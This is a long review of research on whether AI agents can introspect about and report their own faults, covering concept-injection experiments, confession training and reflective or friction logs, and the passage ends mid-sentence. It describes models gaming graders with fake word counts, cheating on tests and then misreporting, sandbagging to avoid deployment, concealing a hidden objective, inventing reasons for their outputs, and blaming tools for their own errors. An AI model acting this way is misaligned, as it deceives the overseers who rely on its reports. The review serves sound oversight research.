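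A model can also predict its own behaviour without knowing the causes. Binder and colleagues, cited by Lindsey, trained models to predict how they would answer hypothetical questions. The models predicted their own answers better than other models trained to predict those answers. But as Binder and colleagues noted, a model could do this by silently working out its answer and then describing it, which would show what it would do but not why. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also found that leading models have some access to their own tendencies that outsiders lack, though this ability did not carry over easily from one model or task to another.

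### Concept injection

Researchers can't check a report about an internal state unless they know what that state is. Lindsey got around this by creating the state, using a method called concept injection:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word such as "bread", record its activations just before it replies, and subtract the average for other words. The remaining pattern, v, represents bread.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its network. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
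3. Meanwhile, add the pattern to the activations at one layer, so that h becomes h + αv, where h is the original activations and α is the strength of the injection. The text of the conversation stays the same.
4. Compare the answers with those from control trials that had no injection.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply made sense, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before using the word for that concept. Without the last condition, a model could write "bread" for no apparent reason and then infer from its own text that the concept had been injected.

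Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 control trials, the released Claude models never reported a thought that wasn't there. They did much worse without a warning. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. This test is closer to the refund agent's situation, since nobody tells the agent that something is about to influence its behaviour. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

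Some models may also notice more than they report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) suppressed the internal pattern that makes Gemma 3 27B refuse requests. The model's detection rate for injected thoughts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suggest that training models to deny having thoughts also discourages them from reporting injected ones.

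### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Models often detect an injection and then name the wrong concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable answers. It named the right concept no more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

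Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, then make up what it is. They compare this to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's account of human self-knowledge, in which people invent explanations for their behaviour after the fact. Some of the detections are also doubtful, since at one setting the injections led Qwen to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often at the same setting, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole result.

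Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking an agent for its reasons. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the answer, the model more often said the word was intentional. Injecting the pattern after the answer did not have a similar effect, so the model seems to have used its earlier state and not just the text. The model also invented reasons why the word had come to mind, when in fact Lindsey had put it there. In the bread example, it recognized that its reason was bizarre and backed down, but in another example the reason was plausible enough for it to state with confidence.

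### What the models may be detecting

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel challenge the idea that these experiments show introspection. They set two conditions for it. The first, privileged access, requires a model's report to depend on internal states in a way the input alone could not explain. The second, second-order computation, requires the report to come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large could detect injections reliably, but it would not meet the second condition.

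Singh and colleagues first re-examined an experiment in which models seemed to read their own activations. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a pattern in a model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers sorted the sentences as well as the model did, using only the word representations that enter the model's first layer. When the groupings were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than if they had always guessed the larger group. The models therefore did not need privileged access to their activations to succeed in the original experiment.

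Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text stays the same. But in Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were always true together. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. When Gemma 3 27B could choose only between an injected thought and nothing, it reported an injected thought in 11% of the real injections and 49% of these prompt manipulations. Llama 3.1 70B did well at telling injections from normal trials, but had trouble once it could also choose "prompt manipulation". With one wording, it labelled 40% of real injections correctly and 38% as prompt manipulations.

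They conclude that the models may be responding to anything irregular. They don't claim to have shown that models can't introspect, and they could not test the Claude models Lindsey used. A general sense that something is wrong could still be useful if it prompts an agent to stop and check its work. But an agent that can't tell an influence in its input from a change inside itself may attribute its own bad habit to the customer's message.

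### Evidence from inside small models

A September 2026 paper on how models detect injections, *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave more support to Lindsey's side. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed models ten words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the word's position or answer "none". The table shows results with the positions labelled 0 to 9 in order.

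| Model | Concept injected: right position | Nothing injected: answered "none" | Random pattern injected: right position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 96.7% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 70.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 93.3% | 0.0% |

The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Thirty-two "gate" heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. When they copied in gate activity from an injection at one position and router activity from an injection at another, the models named the router's position in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate's in 3 to 5%.

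Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be part of introspection, provided the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it into words. They also argue that the models don't react to just any disturbance, since random patterns of the same size produced almost no correct answers. However, they kept only the 300 concepts the models located best and did not filter the random patterns in the same way, which weakens the comparison. The results also come from small models.

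A November study got a different result with random patterns. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered. With a strong injection at the first layer, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Half of the injections were random patterns and the rest were concepts, so even if it located every concept, it must have located at least 79% of the random patterns. It had to pick a sentence, whereas the models in the September study could answer "none", which may explain part of the difference.

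Rubin and colleagues also found that locating an injection may be fairly easy. They trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. A model that learns to locate injections may therefore still have no access to the reasons for its ordinary decisions.

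### Knowledge that models use but don't consult

Researchers can also test introspection without altering anything inside the model. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so its preference between two sentences is log P(S₁) − log P(S₂). Researchers can compare this preference with the model's answer when asked which sentence is better English. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, reasoned that if a model introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a very similar model's probabilities.

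They tested 21 open models from 2024 or earlier, including some near twins that differed only in their random starting values. The main comparison used 294 pairs of sentences on which the models did not all agree. The models answered well above chance, but their answers agreed only weakly with the probabilities they gave the sentences (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25). Their answers agreed about as well with a near twin's probabilities. The models evidently knew a good deal about grammar, but showed no special access to the knowledge they used when writing. Similarly, the refund agent could correctly explain that needless questions annoy customers and still keep asking them.

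Models can sometimes learn to describe their own preferences. Singh and colleagues describe a study by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose products for 100 invented people. Each person had random weights for five features, such as price and noise, and the training text never stated these weights. When asked in a new conversation, the models reported weights that correlated with those behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75. These results give some reason to try training for honest self-report, as in confessions.

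Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used a similar task to show that a model can learn a preference well before it can describe it. Partway through training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report. Smaller models in the same family also learned to choose well, but by the end the reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions tended to contradict their choices.

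*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) offers a possible explanation for why models cannot know some of the causes of their own behaviour. The researchers found a small set of internal representations that models can report and reason with, alongside much more processing that they cannot report. When the researchers suppressed this set, models could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. These representations can hold information useful for a self-audit. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, they showed that the model had noticed a bug in code it was reading. However, a habit such as ending every message with a question might depend mostly on processing that the model cannot report.

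### Whether detecting harm requires introspection

These results might suggest that self-audit is hopeless. The argument would be:

1. To detect the harm it causes, an agent must introspect.
2. Models introspect poorly.
3. Therefore, agents cannot detect the harm they cause.

The second premise has reasonable support. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Much of the evidence comes from small or older models, though, and injected patterns differ from the ordinary causes of behaviour. Even if the premise is true, "poorly" allows for some success, and a detector that caught 20% of problems could be worth having if it raised few false alarms. Lindsey's 100 control trials produced no false alarms, but the true rate could still be as high as about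 3%. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 sessions contained a problem, the detector would find two of them and raise about 30 false alarms.

The first premise is false for harm that shows in outcomes. To discover that a refund notice was false, the agent has to compare it with the payment system's records. To discover that a question was needless, it has to find the customer's earlier answer in the transcript. If reminders drive customers away, the number of blocked addresses will show it. Neither a clerk nor the agent itself would need to know anything about the agent's activations to make these checks. When agents miss such harm, it is often because they lack evidence or fail to recognize what it means, and better introspection would fix neither problem.

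The premise is more plausible when applied to why a habit recurs. The transcripts may show that the agent sends two reminders after every exchange, but not whether the cause is a line in its instructions, a tendency from training, or an example it once saw in a customer's message. The shop needs to know the cause because each one needs a different fix.

It is also more plausible when the question is whether the agent chose a default deliberately. An agent might send a second reminder because it weighed the benefit against the annoyance, or because it never considered leaving the reminder out. The transcript could look the same in both cases. Any reasoning included in the transcript is some evidence, but anyone can read it, and it may leave out what actually caused the agent to send the reminder.

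Even for these questions, the shop can get evidence beyond introspection by changing one possible cause at a time and seeing whether the habit stops.

### Asking the agent why

Suppose the refund agent explains its confirmation questions this way: "I asked four customers this week to confirm a colour they had already told me. My instructions say to verify order details before a refund. I was worried about refunding the wrong item, and I tend to be cautious. From now on, I will ask only when a detail is missing."

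The agent can know that its count of four customers is right if it has this week's transcripts and has read them correctly. The count requires no introspection, and a clerk could confirm it in a few minutes.

The rule about verifying details is just as easy to find in the instructions. It is harder to know whether the rule caused the questions, since an agent looking for an explanation could pick any rule that seems to fit. The shop could replay 100 of the conversations with the rule and 100 without it. If the agent asks a needless question in 60 of the first set and 12 of the second, the rule is probably a major cause. If the numbers are 60 and 57, the rule explains very little, even though it was a sensible reason for the agent to give.

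The agent's claim that it was worried is the one most likely to be a reconstruction. Reasoning recorded at the time might show that the agent considered the risk of refunding the wrong item, but not that this risk determined its decision. Without such a record, the claim resembles the reasons Opus 4.1 invented for Lindsey's words. One of those reasons sounded plausible but was false. Moving the review to a fresh context may make the agent a fairer judge, but it could make this problem worse, because the model then has only the transcript, not the activations from the original conversation.

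The agent's description of itself as cautious might reflect a real preference from training, as some of the reports about invented shoppers did, or it might be a guess, since many AI assistants are cautious and plenty of text says so. The shop could give the same transcripts to a different model and ask it to explain the habit. If that model also attributes the habit to caution, the agent's explanation may still be true, but it isn't evidence that the agent has special knowledge of itself.

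The promise to ask less is a prediction. The shop can test it by counting the needless questions in next week's transcripts.

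## Whether models can be trained to report their own faults

An agent that leaves a fault out of its report may not know about the fault, or may know and withhold it. For example, an agent processing a refund might misread a rejected payment as approved and so be unaware of the fault. If it notes the rejection and still reports a refund, it is unwilling to disclose the fault, at least in its behaviour. Rewarding honest reports in training could make an agent more willing to disclose what it knows, but it would help an unaware agent only if it also taught the agent to check its work better.

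Agents that cheat usually show signs of knowing it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (October 2026) covers 467 episodes in which agents cheated on tasks whose tests conflicted with the specification. In 454 of them (97%), two judges agreed that the agent had recognized the conflict in its reasoning, but what agents then told the user varied widely by model. *The Agent Knew* (2026) gives figures for four open-weight models that took an unauthorized action after reading the fact that ruled it out. The share of false reports afterwards was 5% for Gemma-4, 7% for gpt-oss, 46% for Qwen3.8 and 71% for Muse. Such large differences suggest that training can affect how candid a model is.

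### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method aimed mainly at unwillingness. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to produce a second output called a confession:

1. The model answers the user. Its reward for the answer combines many qualities, such as correctness, style, helpfulness and safety.
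2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, asks for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied, including unstated ones. It gives a verdict on each, with reasons, and then lists any uncertainties and difficult judgment calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the report on whether the list is complete, the verdicts are accurate and the uncertainties are all there. This score counts only towards the report.

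A model loses no reward in training by admitting a fault, because the report can't change the reward for the answer. Suppose that during training the refund agent sends a false refund notice that fools the grader and earns 8 points out of 10. If it then admits that the notice was false, it keeps the 8 points and also earns a high score for the report. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to a tip line that rewards wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained.

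The ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions could become less reliable if developers used them to train away the behaviour they reveal. It reports that OpenAI applied confession training 25% of the time, on examples separate from those used to train the answers.

Even when answers and reports are rewarded separately, the same network produces both, so training one could affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training a small add-on to the network to do the honest reporting. The add-on is switched off while the main model works, so training it can't change the main model's behaviour.

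### An example with sentence lengths

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes in its reasoning that exact counts are hard to guarantee and settles for an approximation. It then writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. In the English translation that OpenAI published, one of the sentences labelled 12 has 20 words.

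The labels could fool a grader that is bad at counting. In its confession, however, the model judged each objective separately. It found that the letter described the sport and the chef's first impression of it, but that the sentence lengths were wrong despite the labels. A single overall verdict might have hidden this error, since most of the letter was fine.

### Whether honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward

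The judge that scores confessions is also a language model, and a model in training might learn to fool it too. Barak and colleagues accept this, but argue that telling the truth is usually easier. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so faking earns more reward. In its confession, the model could try to fool the judge, again with a 50% chance of success, or it could show exactly how it faked the solution. Admitting the fake earns more reward if the judge accepts the admission more than half the time.

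The first of the argument's two premises is that an honest admission is easy to produce. This is true when the model knows what it did, as with the chef's letter, where it only had to point to the labels. But if the refund agent has misread a rejection as an approval, it has to find the mistake before it can admit it, and finding it may be as hard as avoiding it was.

The second premise is that an honest admission is easy to verify. If a report admits that one sentence has the wrong length, a judge only has to count its words. Checking a report that admits nothing is much harder, because the judge would have to search the whole answer for faults.

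The reward therefore favours an admission only if the judge is more likely to accept it than to accept a report that omits the fault. With mild friction, the judge may be more likely to accept the report that omits it. Suppose the refund agent admits that its second reminder was unnecessary, and the judge agrees 80% of the time. If the agent doesn't mention the reminder, the judge overlooks the omission 95% of the time. With these invented numbers, training would teach the agent to leave the reminder out. Developers could counter this by penalizing omissions heavily or giving the judge more time to look for them.

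OpenAI tested the argument by training a model on sentence-length tasks, using a deliberately weak judge to grade both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with false labels, so the judge became worse at spotting wrong sentence lengths. The confessions still improved, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This supports both premises, but word counts are unusually easy to check. The researchers also didn't repeat the experiment without confession training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from it.

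Confession training doesn't need labels showing which answers were faulty, so developers could use it on ordinary tasks, including ones where nobody has recorded the friction. On those tasks, the judge would have to apply its own standard for what counts as friction. Tang and colleagues found that a model reviewing coding sessions often flagged things the developer had shown no sign of minding. A confession judge with the same tendency would reward the refund agent for reporting friction that no customer had felt.

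### What the published rates measure

OpenAI reports that, averaged across its tests, the rate of false negatives was 4.4%, meaning the share of all answers in which the model fell short of its instructions and did not confess. Secondary accounts also give an average confession rate of 74.3%, which appears to be the share of faulty answers that the model confessed to. If so, it did not confess to about a quarter of its faulty answers.

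Both figures can be true because most answers were probably not faulty. If both figures came from a single pool of answers, about 17% of those answers would have been faulty, since 17% × 25.7% is about 4.4%. But averages across separate tests can't be combined this way. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40 of 100 answers on one test and confesses to 38, then misbehaves in 2 of 100 on another and confesses to one. Its average confession rate is 72.5%, the mean of 95% and 50%, while its average false-negative rate is 1.5%. A low false-negative rate may therefore mean only that the model rarely misbehaved.

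*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of OpenAI's paper, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 tests. It also breaks down the results of five tests for hallucination (making up facts) as percentages of all answers. These add up to only 95.3%, and the summary doesn't explain the rest.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
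| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures give the confessions a recall of about 93% (39.2 out of 42.1) and a precision of about 78% (39.2 out of 50.2). The model also confessed in about 21% of the answers where it had not hallucinated, which would be a serious problem where faults are rare. If the refund agent confessed at the same rates in 1,000 conversations, 40 of them with a false notice, it would report about 37 of the 40 and raise about 200 false alarms, and someone at the shop would have to check them all.

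False confessions may be less common in some newer models. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as making up citations. Llama 3.3 70B confessed to each trait in 17.5 to 20% of the questions about it, compared with 0 to 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. But some of Llama's confessions may have been partly true, because models sometimes make up citations without being trained to.

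### What the training changed

ML Safety Newsletter concludes that the trained model was much more likely to confess than the default model. But the chart it reproduces compares the model's confessions with what the same model volunteered in its main answers. A model could easily admit more in a confession because someone asked for one. To measure the effect of training, researchers need to ask for confessions both before and after training.

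Barak and colleagues made this comparison with a newer and somewhat better version of the training. A judge model sorted the confessions into five categories, according to whether the model:

- named the misbehaviour and marked an objective as failed because of it
- mentioned the misbehaviour elsewhere in the report
- said it was unsure whether the misbehaviour had occurred
- did not mention the misbehaviour
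- denied the misbehaviour

When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to mark the objective as failed and less likely to say it was unsure. When it had behaved well, training made little difference, because the untrained model already tended to deny misbehaviour or not mention it.

The improvement may have come from more careful checking rather than greater honesty. OpenAI's researchers attributed almost all of the trained model's missed faults to confusion. They also found no deliberate omissions by the model before training, so there may have been little dishonesty for the training to correct. More careful checking is still useful to an operator who wants to find friction, but these results give little evidence about whether the training would work on an agent that hides its faults.

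*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. It then gave the model a hidden objective to pursue alongside the user's task, with pressure to conceal it. When questioned afterwards, the model tended to disclose the objective. But the training deliberately made the model less accurate on factual questions, so a shop would not want to apply it unchanged to its refund agent.

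After confession training, fewer of the model's confessions counted as full admissions on one of OpenAI's tests for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model had learned that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. VentureBeat quotes a frank confession from a similar test: "The user wanted correct answers, but we sabotaged half of them." Barak and colleagues read the confessions that did not count and found that most were borderline. In these, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

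### Confessions compared with the model's reasoning

A company can also look for faults by having a second model monitor the agent's written reasoning. Barak and colleagues gave such a monitor the confession, either with the reasoning or in place of it. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, but confessions sometimes improved its results. Several of the tests suited confessions poorly because they measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, not whether the model had done something wrong.

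Operators who can read a model's reasoning therefore have little reason to stop. Confessions could be more useful when the reasoning isn't available, because OpenAI found that they still worked when the model answered without writing out any reasoning.

A monitor sees only text, whereas a model writing a confession also has access to the activations from its original answer. Barak and colleagues suggest that this access could make confessions more accurate, and propose testing whether models confess more accurately about their own transcripts than about other models'. The same test could instead show that models are too lenient about their own transcripts, because a confession takes place in the original conversation and is therefore open to self-attribution bias. Training for honesty might reduce that bias, but OpenAI's published results don't compare confessions with reviews in a fresh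 context.

### Why friction often escapes a confession

Barak and colleagues found that the model was less likely to confess a fault that came from confusion than one that was intentional. Confusion was common when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. Friction often comes from confusion too. The refund agent may ask about the colour of the jacket because it missed the customer's earlier answer. If it still hasn't noticed that answer when it writes its confession, it will report that it collected the necessary details as instructed.

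Ambiguous instructions could keep an agent from reporting the reminders as a fault. If the shop told its agent to "keep customers informed and encourage feedback", the agent could send two reminders and sincerely mark the instruction as fulfilled. The list of uncertainties partly solves this, because an agent can mention a judgment call without deciding whether it was a mistake. It could write that it was unsure whether customers wanted the second reminder, but only if it recognized that sending it was a choice.

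A confession also has a fixed structure, which limits what it can reveal. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer every question in the report honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A model's reasoning can reveal such problems because it has no fixed structure. The instruction to list unstated objectives helps, since the refund agent could in principle add "avoid wasting the customer's time" to its list. But the agent would have to identify that objective first, and the judge would have to detect if it was missing.

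The shop could ask more specific questions, such as requiring the agent to list every question it asked and quote any earlier message in which the customer had answered it. The agent would then have to search the transcript and would probably find the message where the customer gave the colour of the jacket. But the shop can ask this only after it has learned that needless questions are a problem. A general question such as "Did you annoy the customer?" covers more kinds of friction, but the answer depends on the agent's judgment, which may produce many false alarms.

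OpenAI's report format also covers only the model's last answer. In Sheahan's case of "nagging opt-ins", the model could confess accurately to each of the eight turns separately and never mention the repetition. The request for a confession would therefore need to cover the whole conversation.

Coding agents sometimes admit a fault when a user asks about it specifically. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects cases in which a user challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent then acknowledged that the claim was inaccurate or unsupported. These users already suspected a problem and knew which claim to challenge. The collection includes only cases that ended in an admission, so it can't show how often agents admit a fault when challenged. Some agents may also have given in to a user who was wrong.

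### Tests on long tasks and mild faults

*Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) is the closest test on long agent tasks. It found that training agents to flag their own covert misbehaviour carried over to unfamiliar and much longer tasks, but it did not test mild or accidental faults.

Newer models may also volunteer more information. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agents that had not cheated mentioned a conflict between their instructions and the tests in 54.6% of reports for models released before July 2026, and in 87.2% for later ones. But a faulty test is easier to recognize than an annoyed customer, so this doesn't show that newer models would also report friction unprompted.

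Self-reports can also cover habits that a model acquired in training. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviour it learned from a particular dataset. It detected all seven implanted behaviours, while an earlier method missed some and consistently reported wrong behaviours in their place. The new method still reported nonexistent behaviours, though about half as many, so a company would need to check its reports. If the shop had trained its refund agent on old customer-service chats, such a tool might reveal that the agent had learned to ask for confirmation too often. But the paper describes more serious hidden behaviours, such as giving false answers or harmful advice under narrow conditions.

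No published study appears to have tested whether confession training helps agents report needless questions, unwanted messages or other mild friction during long tasks. The strongest results so far concern clear violations, especially ones the model knew about.

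## Reflective logs and harm that shows only across many sessions

A confession covers one answer or, at most, one conversation. It is a poor way to detect the harm from the refund agent's reminders, because a single reminder does little harm and customers block the shop's address later. An agent would have to compare many sessions to detect this kind of harm. A language model normally starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so some developers have their agents keep a reflective log of what went wrong and what to change.

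### How a reflective log works

Designs vary, but a typical log for the refund agent would involve five steps:

1. During a session, the agent records events, for example that a customer wrote "I already told you that".
2. At the end, it summarizes them: "Asked for the colour of the jacket, which the customer had already given."
3. Once a week, the agent or a separate program groups similar summaries and finds eleven about repeated questions.
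4. The agent turns the pattern into a rule: "Before asking for a detail, search the conversation for it."
5. The software that runs the agent adds the rule to its instructions in later sessions.

OpenAI and Factory also group similar cases, but mainly for their own staff and systems. With a reflective log, the agent itself receives the results of this grouping.

These logs come partly from a method for retrying failed tasks. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had one model attempt a task, an evaluator score the attempt, and another model briefly explain what had gone wrong. The first model read this explanation before trying again. The agent eventually completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks, such as finding a spatula. An agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

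In Reflexion, the agent received an outside signal when it had failed. The household simulator signalled when a task was complete, and a fixed rule triggered a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. On quiz questions, software compared each answer with the correct one. The refund agent gets no such signal when it sends an unwanted reminder. Reflexion also kept only the last one to three reflections and used them to retry the same task, so it was not designed to find patterns across different customers.

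The other origin is the friction log, which software teams developed. *An introduction to friction logging* (Hammerly, 2018) explains how Google's staff use them. Someone picks a simple task, such as uploading a picture of a cat to Google's cloud storage, and writes down everything they do and feel while doing it. They mark delightful moments in green, frustrating ones in yellow, and places where an ordinary user would have given up in red. Then they send the log to people who can fix the product. Many of the problems would look too trivial for a bug report, but together they can make a product that nobody wants to use.

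### Friction suffered and friction caused

People write friction logs about friction they experience themselves. Hammerly recommends having new employees write them, because insiders avoid the problems by instinct. An agent is well placed to write such a log about its own tools. But when it deals with a customer, the agent is the product, and the customer is the user who experiences the friction.

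Many agent logs cover only the friction that the agent encounters. *blotter-cli 0.15.0*, a small program that gives agents a "complaint box", collects problems such as broken links and missing tools. Its example entry describes a test command that finds no files because it runs in the wrong folder. Such complaints can help developers, but the refund agent could file hundreds of them about the slow payment system and never mention its own reminders.

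An agent may also record its own mistakes as faults in its tools. In AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies operate computers, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an "Atlas of Friction". According to AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Gemini once led the other agents through a week of debugging in which they documented 26 bugs. The project's director then told them their problems were mainly user error. Some of Gemini's difficulties were real, but AI Digest's profile of *Gemini 2.5 Pro* says it blamed its tools before checking and backed down only when shown logs. A shop that counted the entries in such a log would blame its software for problems caused mainly by the agent.

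### An agent that logs its own harm

Bob, an agent that works on open-source software for a developer called Erik, also keeps a log of harm it has caused. Bob's *170 Incidents Later* describes 170 incidents from more than 4,000 sessions up to 19 April 2026. This is one agent's account of itself, so the rates may not apply to other agents, but it shows in unusual detail how such a log can go wrong.

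Every night, three detectors collect problems that people have labelled as incidents, new lessons Bob has written to correct a harmful habit, and social media drafts that failed a quality check. The most common type of incident was over-engagement, such as over-eager posting, with 57 cases (33.5%). There were also 30 rejected social media drafts, 27 new lessons, 14 broken software builds and 4 mass file deletions.

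The total of 170 is therefore not a count of people harmed. Rejected drafts show a harmful tendency, but the quality check caught them before publication. Counting new lessons as incidents also makes Bob look more harmful the more carefully it learns from its mistakes.

Erik flagged 13% of the 154 incidents attributed to the model in the log, and 73% of the 15 attributed to infrastructure, such as a service going down. Bob concludes that Erik, its operator, notices shocking failures and overlooks gradual ones. This is plausible, but the log's design alone could produce much of the gap. Two of the detectors look for things the model did, whether or not Erik noticed them. Infrastructure faults enter the log mainly when a person reports them, so those Erik missed would mostly be absent. He also flagged more model incidents than infrastructure faults, about 20 against 11.

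Bob could link only 19 of the incidents (11%) to a particular session. For the rest, neither Bob nor Erik can easily check the transcript to see what led to the problem. Bob had also set the severity scores itself when it built the detectors, and no one else had calibrated them. An agent that is lenient towards its own actions could give its worst habits low scores, which would draw attention away from them. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent stores a mistaken episode with too high a grade and later retrieves it as a good example.

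Adding the detector for new lessons raised the apparent rate of harm. Incidents of this class were absent from the log for the previous 180 days, then made up 32% of incidents in the latest 30. If all 27 cases fell in those 30 days, the log gained about 84 incidents, 57 of them from other sources, so the new detector raised the count by almost half without any change in Bob's behaviour. Bob could make a fair comparison by running the new detector on its old records too, or by leaving the detector's results out of both periods.

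An error in the opposite direction can make an agent look worse than it is. The first count of idle sessions in *Measuring Agent Friction* (Bob, 2026) included routine status checks, which often correctly report that nothing has happened. Removing them cut the idle rate from about 65% to about 5%.

### Detection by a separate program

Bob built many of its own detectors. An alternative is to have a separate program read the agent's logs. Cruz (2025), in *VIGIL*, describes such a program, in which fixed rules make most of the decisions and a language model helps to write the repairs. It works as follows:

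1. Rules convert each logged event into an "emotion" with an intensity from 0 to 1. A long delay might become frustration at 0.9, and a success becomes relief. These are only labels, and Cruz does not claim that the program feels anything.
2. The program stores the emotions and merges repeats that occur within five minutes. Each one fades over time according to I × 0.5^(t/h), where I is the original intensity, t is the number of hours since the event, and h is 12 hours by default.
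3. It sorts them into "roses" (successes), "buds" (opportunities) and "thorns" (faults).
4. It proposes changes to the agent's code and to one section of its instructions, while a check prevents changes to the section that defines the agent's identity.

Cruz tested this on Robin-A, an artificial agent that set reminders. In all 12 logged cases, Robin-A told users that a reminder was set without waiting for the scheduling system to confirm it, which resembles the refund agent's false notices. Confirmation took 97 seconds on average. After the proposed changes, Robin-A no longer did this, and the average delay fell to 8 seconds. VIGIL's diagnostic step crashed during the test, but VIGIL identified the conflict in its own code and suggested a fix, which a person then made.

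The test involved one artificial agent, and VIGIL already contained a strategy for making success messages wait for confirmation, so the test showed that VIGIL could match a fault to a known remedy. Detecting the refund agent's reminders would be harder. The email system logs each reminder as a success, which VIGIL's rules would convert to relief, so VIGIL could classify an unwanted reminder as a rose.

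The later, 2026 version of Cruz's *VIGIL* addresses faults that appear only across sessions. It compares VIGIL with three other monitoring systems on 20 agents over seven episodes. Only VIGIL detected new types of failure, which it did in the fourth episode. Another system, ARM, reacts only when an agent clearly misses a service target, and it did not detect gradual drift for five episodes. None of the four systems raised a false alarm.

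VIGIL gave identical results with three different random seeds. Cruz presents this as a strength, since a fixed set of rules is predictable, but identical repeats add little evidence about accuracy. Twenty agents over seven episodes give at most 140 chances for a false alarm. Even if none occurred, the true rate could still be about 2%, or 20 in every 1,000 healthy episodes.

How quickly emotions fade also affects which harm VIGIL can find. With the default setting, an event of intensity 0.9 counts for 0.45 after 12 hours and about 0.00005 after a week. This works well for a fault that suddenly starts occurring many times a day, but a fault that appears once a week would have almost disappeared from the record before it happened again. An operator looking for slow harm would therefore need a much longer half-life.

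### Why one session can be too few

The refund agent's reminders are hard to spot in one session because their consequences come later and each transcript looks harmless by itself. Harm may also consist of a difference in rates. Suppose 3% of the refund agent's customers complain. The agent adopts a new rule, and the rate falls to 2%. A single complaint can't show this, because customers complain under both rules. The usual formula for how many sessions the shop needs in each period is:

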